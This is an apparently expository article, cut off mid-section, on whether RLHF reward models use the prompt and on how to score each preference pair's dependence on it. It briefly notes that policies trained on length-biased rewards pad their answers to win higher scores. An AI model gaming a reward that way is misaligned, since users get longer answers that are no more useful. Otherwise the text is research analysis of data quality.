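# Reweighting or filtering preference pairs by how much the prompt matters

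## What is a preference pair, and where does the prompt enter?

A preference pair consists of a prompt to a language model and two responses to it. The response that an annotator judged better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any prompt and response. They then use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several draft answers. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

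In many pairs, a reader could guess the winner without seeing the prompt, because one response is rude, garbled, or much longer. A reward model can fit such pairs while making little use of what the user asked. Some researchers therefore estimate how much each pair depends on its prompt, then remove or give less weight to the pairs that depend on it least. It is unclear whether this improves reward fidelity, meaning how well the learned reward matches the intended preference, including on prompts and pairings absent from training. It may instead discard useful signal.

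### From comparisons to a score

Developers ask for comparisons because they are easy to get right. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons are also easier than absolute grades. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the safer or more accurate of two. The annotator can also be another language model or a program that checks answers.

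A reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added on top. The network takes in the prompt and response as a single text, and the added layer turns its internal state at the last token into one number. The prompt is therefore always available to the network, but whether the network uses it depends on what the training pairs reward.

Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran 113 reward models this way, with 16 candidate answers per prompt. In policy training, the scores change the language model itself (the "policy"). Training raises the average reward of the policy's answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as:

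$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r$ is the reward, KL measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers is from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of loss, so most of what follows also applies to it.

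### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of the reward, the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is

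$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The quantity $\Delta$ is the reward gap. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, averaged over all pairs, which amounts to making the observed labels as probable as possible.

Only the gap appears in this loss, and that has a consequence for the prompt. Suppose the reward is a sum of three terms, one depending on the prompt alone, one on the response alone, and one on how the two fit together:

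$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $a(x)$ appears twice and subtracts away:

$$\Delta = \big[b(y_c) - b(y_r)\big] + \big[c(x,y_c) - c(x,y_r)\big]$$

If a reward model added a thousand points to every answer about medicine, neither its loss nor its usefulness would change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Best-of-N selection doesn't change either, because all N candidates share a prompt and get the same extra points.

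The response-only term $b(y)$ does not cancel. It contributes the first bracket, the prompt-free gap, which is the same for every prompt. The second bracket is the prompt-related gap. These names follow *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which splits the reward in much the same way. The algebra alone does not determine the split, because we can move any response-only amount from $c$ into $b$ without changing the total. Determining it requires an extra rule about how the prompt-related part should behave across prompts.

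The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets. A gap of 3 gives the same loss whether it comes entirely from the responses or entirely from the prompt. Mao and colleagues add that there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset contains, so a given pair of responses typically appears only once, with one prompt. The training data then has no second prompt that reverses the preference between the same two responses, so a reward model could still lower its loss without using the prompts at all.

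### Why easy pairs stop mattering

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ by following the gradient of the loss, which for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \Delta$$

The direction, $\nabla_\theta \Delta$, is the parameter change that widens the gap. Its multiplier, $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong answer.

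| Reward gap | Loss | Gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 0, the model favors neither response and the multiplier is 0.5. By a gap of 3, the multiplier falls to about 0.05. Easy pairs therefore have little effect on training even though no one removes them, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as "a form of implicit hard-example mining".

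This is of limited help because the multiplier depends on the total gap, not on where the gap came from. Take a pair in which the chosen response is both longer and better suited to the prompt. If the model has already learned a preference for length that adds 3 points to the gap, the multiplier drops to 0.05, and the model then learns very little from the pair about suiting the response to the prompt.

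The size of the update also depends on $\nabla_\theta \Delta$, as well as on the multiplier. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that $\nabla_\theta \Delta$ grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are far apart, so they produce a larger update than two near-identical programs, one with a fatal bug, even when the model is equally wrong about both pairs. The loss therefore concentrates on mistakes about responses that look different, rather than on the model's mistakes in general.

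### Four reasons for a label

The invented pairs below all have the same form, and a reward model could reach a gap of 3 on any of them. They differ in the reason for the label.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | Wellington. | The prompt |
| How do I descale a kettle? | Boil equal parts water and white vinegar in it, wait an hour, then rinse. | Vinegar the kettle is boil, obviously, you idiot. | General quality |
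| When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? | The correct date, under a heading, with five bullet points about the crew | 20 July 1969. | An artifact |
| What is 17 × 6? | 112 | 102 | A mistake |

In the capitals pair, neither response is better in itself. If the prompt asked about New Zealand instead, the other response would win. A faithful reward model would give a gap of, say, 3 under the first prompt and −3 under the second, so the prompt-free gap would be zero. In general, a model can fit pairs like this only by using the prompt.

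In the kettle pair, by contrast, the rejected response is incoherent and abusive, so it would lose under almost any prompt, including prompts that the vinegar recipe does not answer either. Coherence and civility are part of general quality, which matters for nearly every prompt, so a reward model should learn a large prompt-free gap here.

Both responses in the Moon pair are correct, and the annotator picked the longer, more heavily formatted one. Suppose the instructions told annotators to reward only accuracy. Length and formatting are then artifacts, meaning features that predict the label but that annotators were not meant to reward. If many annotators prefer longer, more heavily formatted responses, a reward model will learn that preference, and a policy trained on that reward will pad its answers.

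The arithmetic pair has its label backwards (17 × 6 is 102). According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), such errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality, since annotators rarely mistake a much better answer for a much worse one. A reward model that can multiply will give this pair a negative gap, and at a gap of −3 the multiplier is 0.95. The loss therefore updates the model most strongly on a pair that should be ignored. The size of the loss alone does not distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model has not yet learned to predict.

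Without the prompts, the winners of the capitals and arithmetic pairs can only be guessed. The winners of the kettle and Moon pairs are still easy to predict, because one kettle response is gibberish and one Moon response is longer. These two are context-independent pairs, meaning that the responses alone are enough to predict the winner. Any score that measures only how much the label depends on the prompt will group them together, even though the reward model should learn to reject gibberish but not to favor padding. The main difficulty is that removing the group gets rid of the preference for padding but also some of the evidence against abuse and gibberish. How much that loss matters depends on what the remaining pairs still cover.

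Real pairs are messier than these, because the same feature can be both a good reason to prefer an answer and a misleading cue. Zhao describes annotators who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. Their judgement is sound, but length still predicts the label, so a policy can exploit it by writing longer answers that are no more useful.

### Filtering, reweighting and prioritising

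Suppose someone has a score for how much each pair depends on its prompt. There are several ways to act on it, and they are easiest to compare through a weighted version of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

Ordinary training sets every weight $w_i$ to 1. Filtering permanently sets some weights to 0, usually before training begins. It is simple and reduces training compute, but a pair removed by mistake stays out of training. Many experiments use the Skywork preference mix, a curated set of 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

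Reweighting keeps every pair but weights them unequally. Xie and colleagues correct the problem with distance by dividing each pair's weight by the distance between its two representations. With a two-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 pairs, accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 75.4% to 80.7%, while the average over all categories rose only from 72.3% to 73.6%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tests another rule, which multiplies the loss by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, so slight and error-prone preferences count for less. Neither rule takes the prompt into account, but the weights could instead come from a score for prompt dependence.

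Prioritising means choosing at each step which pairs to train on, using the current reward model. Mao and colleagues compute the prompt-free gap of every pair in a batch, update on the pairs with small gaps, and put the others back for a later draw. A pair set aside early can still contribute once the model has changed. The drawbacks are that the scores have to be recomputed throughout training and that the selection depends on a partly trained model.

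### The datasets and the tests

Three public datasets recur in this literature. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) takes its pairs from Reddit, where votes decide which of two comments under a post counts as chosen. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains crowd workers' choices between two replies in conversations that test either helpfulness or harmlessness. UltraFeedback contains several models' responses to each prompt, rated by GPT-4 instead of people.

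The tests evaluate either the reward model or the final policy. RewardBench measures how often the reward model scores the right response above the wrong one in chat, safety and reasoning. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of them have one right answer among four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench evaluate the policy. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges how often the policy's answers beat those of a reference model, and a length-controlled version of this win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In MT-Bench, a language model grades two-turn conversations.

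Most of these tests reward both general quality and attention to the prompt, so a good score could come from either. The Focus domain of RewardBench 2 comes closest to separating them. Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt slightly and used the answers to the rewritten versions as the wrong responses. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response gives a competent account of the bombings' environmental effects. That response is wrong only because it answers a different question. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from the same starting model on two different sets of pairs. The best model scored 71.3% on Focus with a mix of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and 93.7% with the 80,000 Skywork pairs. The choice of pairs alone made a difference of 22 points, but the two sets differ in many ways besides prompt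 dependence, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

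## Do reward models neglect the prompt?

Current reward models do use the prompt. They usually score a response much lower when it is paired with the wrong question. They are much weaker at the harder task of changing which of two sensible responses they prefer when the prompt changes, and ordinary benchmarks seldom test this.

Neglect is possible because a reward model can lower its loss without using the prompt. In an example from *RRM* (2024), if 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this but doesn't force it. A reward model starts out as a language model that has already learned from ordinary text which answers tend to follow which questions, and it may keep using that knowledge.

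### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on two of its training datasets. For each pair, they computed the reward gap under the original prompt, then recomputed it with other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. The new gaps stayed centred near the original values.

Most of this model's reward gap on these pairs is therefore prompt-free, but that is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. In the kettle pair above, one response is abusive gibberish and should lose under a random prompt too. The capitals pair is less clear. If the random prompt asks how to descale a kettle, "Canberra" and "Wellington" are both useless answers, and no annotator has judged which is worse. A faithful reward model should presumably give a gap near zero, but a gap of 3 does little harm, since hardly anyone needs to rank two irrelevant answers. A question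 about the capital of New Zealand would be a better test, because the preference ought to reverse, but random draws almost never produce such a prompt.

The reward gap also hides any change that shifts both responses' scores equally. Suppose two responses score 5 and 2 under their own prompt and −4 and −7 under a random one. The gap is 3 both times, even though each response has lost 9 points for being off-topic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out this cancellation and instead look at how single responses score under their own prompt and four random ones. They used responses from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. Across seven reward models, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. The average drop under a wrong prompt was 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations of the model's normal scores. The drop was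 smaller, 1.1 to 2.6, when the wrong prompt set a related task.

To check whether some prompts attract high scores whatever the response, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then beat the random ones no more often than chance, so the effect depends on the fit between prompt and response. Its size also depends on input formatting. Leaving out the end-of-text marker cut the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the models, so anyone repeating a swap test has to use the model's exact input format.

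The two results are compatible, although QRM-Llama3-8B was not among the seven models. A reward model can score two responses much lower when they are irrelevant to the prompt and still leave the gap between them unchanged. That penalty is of limited use in best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt and most are on topic, so it matters more whether the prompt affects their order.

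### Deleting or altering the prompt

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models for mathematics. These models learned from solutions marked right or wrong, not from preference pairs, so the findings apply only in part here. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. Xu and colleagues then repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with it replaced by a question from a different problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. "Outcome" models score the whole solution, and "process" models score each step.

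| Solver and number of solutions | Reward model | No selection | Right question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 16 | Skywork process, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 16 | Skywork process, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 | Llama outcome, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 | Llama process, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

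Deleting the question lowers performance by at most 3 points and preserves most of the benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that the importance of understanding the problem "is overstated".

The results in the last column make this claim hard to accept in full. A model that ignored the question would pick the same solutions whichever question it was given. With the wrong question, however, the two Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection at all. The scores also depended on the details of the question, since changing only its numbers disturbed them even more than substituting another question did.

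Deleting the prompt more likely has so little effect because a worked solution reveals the question. If a solution begins by dividing 120 kilometres by 2 hours, a reader can reconstruct most of the problem. Many chat responses also reveal their prompts. A small effect therefore shows that the response already contains most of what the model needs from the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore a prompt that contradicted the response.

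Deleting the prompt matters more when scores have to be comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt in the older HelpSteer dataset with one fixed instruction. The correlation between a model's average score for the responses to a prompt and their average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't directly train models to score responses comparably across prompts, since it only compares responses to the same prompt.

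### What a model can learn from half the input

Researchers in natural language inference met a similar problem earlier. In that task, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The classifier should need both sentences, but in 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple one on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 67% of a standard dataset, SNLI, correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 34%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that often revealed the label, such as using "nobody" or "no" when they needed a contradiction. Systems that read both sentences did much worse on the test items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so some of their accuracy had come from the same habits.

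In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the premise and the two responses to the hypothesis. The equivalent experiment is to train a reward model without the prompts and measure how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. This is a better test of how well the responses alone predict the preference than deleting prompts from a finished model's input. Training with prompts doesn't require a model to learn every response-only cue, and the model may behave oddly when its input is incomplete. Counting tokens is the crudest response-only baseline.

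A high score for a response-only baseline would need more careful interpretation than a high hypothesis-only score did in language inference, where any cue in the hypothesis alone was an artifact. In preference pairs, some response-only cues reflect general quality, which a reward model should learn. The score also describes the data rather than any particular reward model. A model trained with prompts may use them even on pairs it could have predicted without them.

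Pairs that can be judged from the responses alone make ordinary accuracy hard to interpret. If they make up 80% of a benchmark and the prompt decides the other 20%, a model that ignores the prompt could get the first group right and guess half of the second correctly, for an accuracy of 90%.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, on Preference Bench, which supplies a scoring criterion with every prompt. UltraRM chose the right response 91.0% of the time with the criterion and 88.8% without it. The criterion raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, so the 91.0% score is weak evidence that UltraRM applies criteria.

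### Tests in which the right answer changes

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal set to rule out this shortcut. Each item has one request, two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is better. For example, one request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and the context determines which is wanted. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items, and human checkers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small sample. Every model scores about 50% without the context, as the design guarantees.

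The context is given either as a "criterion", a short sentence naming the features that matter, or as a "scenario", which describes the user's situation and leaves the model to work out which features matter.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| UltraRM 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
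| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |

A reward model trained on ordinary pairs can use context, especially when the context names the feature to look for. These figures probably overstate this ability, because Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the choice easy for anyone who knows the context.

The results are worse when the context conflicts with general quality. Pitis and colleagues also took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and added an instruction to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed the instruction would mostly choose the answers that people had voted against. With the instruction, UltraRM still chose the voters' favourite 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without it, while GPT-4 Turbo did so 39.3% of the time. The instruction is unusual, but the result shows that a large prompt-free gap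 can outweigh an explicit instruction.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related test for personalised reward models, which read examples of a user's earlier choices before scoring responses. The test reverses some of those choices to flip the user's implied taste, then counts how often the model's prediction also flips. It includes only items the model first got right. Because the request and both responses stay the same, cues in the responses alone cannot cause a flip.

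Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, extend the idea from two responses to four. They took prompts from existing benchmarks for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Given all four responses, a language model then wrote a new prompt for each one that made it the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse and formal response. Another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop, which suits a long and casual one. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases. For mathematics and code, Zhou and Li checked that the responses were correct, so that errors would not decide the label.

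Each response is right for a quarter of the prompts, so a scorer that ignored the prompt would get 50% of pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 set-ups, and the highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The related model based on Llama 3.1 scored 68.0%. Two models trained with DPO and used as reward models scored only 54% and 55%. Size did not help much. Qwen3-235B, a far larger general-purpose model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the four responses, scored 69.8% on pairs and picked the best response 49.3% of the time.

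Three of these reward models also appear in the wrong-prompt test of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, which allows a direct comparison.

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random ones | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the prompt | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |

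The Skywork model almost always scores a response higher when it is paired with its original prompt than with unrelated ones, but it picks the most suitable of four relevant responses only half the time. Detecting an irrelevant response is evidently much easier than adapting to what a user wants.

RMGAP probably overstates the problem for everyday use. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, and some labels must be debatable. The responses also differ mainly in style, and a reward model may have a reasonable default style, such as preferring a well-organised answer to a fragmentary one.

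The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt in only 58% of cases. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100% on this measure, so a high score is only good if the model is also accurate. But the low figure shows that a prompt's wording can change the ranking even when its meaning stays the same. A test that only measures whether scores change with the prompt would count this as proper use of the prompt.

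### Neglect by the model or a gap in the data

A reward model can adapt poorly to the prompt for two reasons. The training data may contain too few pairs in which the prompt determines which response is better, so the model has learned all it could from the data. Or the data may contain enough of these pairs, but the model may still learn to rely on cues in the response alone.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's internal representation from a response, reasoning that a response which serves the prompt well should make this easier. They applied it to 300 pairs, a third of them from HH-RLHF and the rest from the mathematics and safety parts of RewardBench 2. The chosen response gave the better reconstruction only about half the time. So the two responses in these pairs tend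 to be equally on topic, and a reward model would gain little on them by learning to check relevance.

The prompt can still matter to the labels. A right and a wrong solution to the same equation are equally on topic, and you need the equation to tell which is right. Lu and colleagues note that in safety pairs the measure can even rank the worse response higher, because a proper refusal may look less relevant than a harmful answer.

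Supplying prompt-dependent pairs is not always enough either. Mao and colleagues took half of the SHP data and added copies of the pairs with an extra sentence in the prompt. The sentence asked for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected response the right choice. A model that used the extra sentence could learn from both versions without conflict. But with ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. After training on both versions, its prompt-free gap favoured the originally rejected responses.

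Pitis and colleagues had more success. They further trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on about 34,000 examples from their reversal data and UltraFeedback. On held-out reversal items, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% with criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% with scenarios. Those items came from the same generator as the training data, but accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built. A lack of suitable training pairs therefore explained a good part of this model's weakness.

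We can't tell why the outcomes differ. Mao and colleagues used a smaller model and only two extra sentences, while Pitis and colleagues used thousands of different contexts and started from an existing reward model. The tests also differed, since RewardBench does not measure reversal. Still, the success with the Mistral model came from adding pairs. Filtering can only raise the share of prompt-dependent pairs already in a dataset, so how much it could help depends on how many there are.

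## How can a pair's dependence on its prompt be scored?

A developer needs a score for each pair to count the prompt-dependent pairs in a dataset or to choose which pairs to keep. One kind of score measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the label. Another measures how much the gap between the two responses' rewards changes when the prompt is replaced. The two scores can differ for the same pair because the first describes the data and the second describes one reward model.

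### Pointwise usable information

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) wanted to measure how hard an example is for a given kind of model. They used usable information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of models, written $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. In practice, the family is usually every model that fine-tuning one starting model could produce. Shannon information, the standard measure, ignores how hard the information is to extract. For example, encrypting a film review doesn't change how much Shannon information it contains about the reviewer's verdict, but a language model can no longer predict the verdict from it.

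To estimate usable information, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune the same starting model twice. One copy learns to predict labels from inputs. The other copy gets an empty input every time, so it can only learn how common each label is. For an input $u$ with the correct label $z$, the pointwise usable information (PVI) is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(u \to z) = \log_2 p_{\text{input}}(z \mid u) - \log_2 p_{\text{empty}}(z)$$

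A PVI of 1 bit means reading the input doubled the probability of the correct label. A negative PVI means the model would have done better without the input. The average PVI over a dataset is the usable information in the input.

These probabilities should come from examples that neither copy trained on, since a model that has memorised a label will predict it confidently even if the input is uninformative. Overtraining also distorts the estimate. On the language-inference dataset SNLI, usable information was lowest after ten passes through the training data, although test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak.

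PVI needs one change before it can measure the role of a prompt. If the two responses appear in random order as A and B, the prompt alone doesn't reveal which one won, so its PVI would be close to zero for every pair. Similarly, in SNLI, the premise alone gave BERT, a small language model, between −0.02 and 0.03 bits, depending on the class. The hypothesis alone provided 0.55 to 0.59 bits, and the two together provided 1.06 to 1.31, so the premise added 0.5 to 0.7 bits once the model had the hypothesis.

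The conditional form, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, captures this. It measures what an input $U$ adds when the model already has some other input $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(U \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, U)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p(z)$ that a model in the family can reach given $B$. In a hate-speech dataset, for example, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 offensive words provided 0.490 bits of information about the label. The words still provided 0.482 bits to a model that already had the text's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), so very little of that information came from sentiment.

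### A score for preference pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues define the conditional form for whole datasets and apply it to classification. The score below applies the same definitions to a single preference pair. The responses take the place of $B$, the prompt takes the place of $U$, and the label is which response won. A developer trains one model to predict the winner from the two responses alone, and trains another copy of the same starting model on the prompt plus the responses. For a held-out pair, the score is

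$$s = \log_2 \frac{p(z \mid x, y_A, y_B)}{p(z \mid y_A, y_B)}$$

where $z$ is the labelled winner. If both models are Bradley-Terry reward models, each probability is $\sigma(\Delta)$, and $s$ is the response-only model's loss minus the full model's loss, divided by $\ln 2$ to convert it to bits.

Scoring an entire training set takes more work, because every pair has to be held out at some point. One way is to split the data into five parts, train both models on four of them, and score the fifth. Repeating this for each part requires ten training runs.

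| Probability without the prompt | Probability with the prompt | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | −1.4 |

We would expect a score of 0.03 bits for the kettle pair, with its abusive gibberish, or the Moon pair, with its padded answer, because a model can guess the winner from the responses alone. Even a perfect full model could only raise the score to 0.15 bits, since a probability of 0.90 can't rise above 1. A pair whose chosen response is both longer and better suited to the prompt could also score 0.03, even if the annotator relied on the prompt, because a model could guess the winner without it.

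The capitals pair would score about 0.85 bits, because "Canberra" and "Wellington" are equally plausible until the model sees which country the user asked about. A pair that starts at even odds can score at most 1 bit. Higher scores occur when the responses alone favor the wrong winner and the prompt corrects the mistake. A rise from 0.10 to 0.90 scores 3.2 bits, which might happen if the user asked for a one-word answer and the annotator chose the shorter response. Such pairs are especially useful for teaching a model to use the prompt, because judging by the responses alone gives the wrong answer.

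For the pair that scores −1.4 bits, the responses alone favour the labelled winner, but given the prompt, the full model favours the other response. The label may be wrong, for example because the annotator chose a polished answer without noticing that it gives the wrong date, while the full model correctly ranked it lower. Or the label may be right, and the model may be wrong because the question is difficult or the instruction is unusual.

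Ethayarajh and colleagues found both wrong labels and model errors among the ten lowest-PVI sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgements. "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.5 bits with the label "ungrammatical", though English speakers can use "chew" without an object. "Wash you!" scored −4.6 bits with the same label, but that label is right and the model was wrong. Someone has to read the strongly negative pairs to tell these cases apart. A filter that removes the lowest scores would treat these pairs like those with scores near zero, even though the prompt changed the prediction a lot.

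Scores near zero are ambiguous too. A small model that can't multiply will give 0.50 to a correctly labelled arithmetic pair with or without the prompt, so the pair will score zero even though the prompt determines which response is better. The kettle pair might get 0.90 from both models and also score zero. It therefore helps to keep both probabilities, not just their ratio.

### A test with video in place of the prompt

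Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, ran nearly the same comparison on preference data. In their dataset, EmoPrefer, people watched a video and chose the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The video serves as the prompt. Yang and colleagues trained one judge on the descriptions alone and another on the descriptions plus video frames and audio, then tested both on 1,625 pairs.

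On average, the video barely helped the judges. The judge with the video scored 66.8 and the judge without it scored 66.5, on a weighted F1 scale where random guessing gets about 50. A simple model given only the length of each description and which system had written it scored 65.8.

The average may hide some pairs on which the video helped. In 552 of the pairs, people preferred the description from the system that usually loses. On these pairs, the judge without the video scored 20.4 and the judge with it scored 27.5. Both scores are poor, but the gap suggests that the video helped slightly when the response-only cue was misleading. The two judges started from different models, which could also explain part of the gap. Scoring individual pairs with two copies of the same model would give a clearer answer.

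Researchers can also remove part of the responses and retrain. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut responses to 40% or 50% of their tokens, and the resulting reward models lost little accuracy on RewardBench. The experiment shows how much of the training signal lies in part of a response, but not how much depends on the prompt, which it left intact.

### Length in SHP and HH-RLHF

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) used PVI and its conditional form to look for artifacts in preference datasets. Their model was T5-base, a small language model from Google. The table shows how many bits of usable information about the winner they measured in SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

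| What the model receives | SHP | HH-helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.117 | not reported |
| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Full input, beyond what length provides | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Input after making both responses equally long | 0.031 | not reported |

These amounts are small, because an evenly balanced choice between A and B contains 1 bit. A well-calibrated model that was equally sure about every pair would extract 0.117 bits if it were right about 70% of the time, 0.066 bits at about 65%, and 0.037 bits at about 61%. Length alone therefore predicts much of what T5-base can predict in SHP, and rather less in HH-helpful.

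The SHP figures also show that "usable" information means information that the particular model can use. Length provides 0.066 bits and the full input adds another 0.069, for a total of 0.135. That is more than the 0.117 bits that the model got from the full input alone, even though the full input already determines the lengths. T5-base probably used length better when it received the difference directly. The last row is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues equalised the lengths by repeating the shorter response, which produces odd text.

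None of their tests isolates the prompt. Besides length, they tested three features:

- Profane words helped to predict the preferred response in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF but did not contain all the usable information. One version of this test did take the words from the user's query, but it predicted the text of the preferred response and not which of two responses won.
- Word rarity provided only 0.006 bits in SHP, below the threshold of 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues set, though it passed in some specialist forums such as askscience.
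- Non-English words provided 0.0003 bits in UltraFeedback, out of 0.0247 for the full input.

The length results limit how much the prompt can contribute. In SHP, T5-base extracts an average of 0.069 bits per pair beyond what the length difference provides, and this comes from the prompt and the wording of the responses combined. The prompt can therefore add at most that much on average for T5-base, though a larger model might extract more. A useful minority of pairs could still depend on the prompt. If 8% of pairs scored 0.85 bits and the rest scored zero, the average would be about 0.07.

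### Swapping the prompt instead of removing it

Mao and colleagues turn the swap test described earlier into a score for each pair. They give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses, and use a binary search to find the prompt-free gap.

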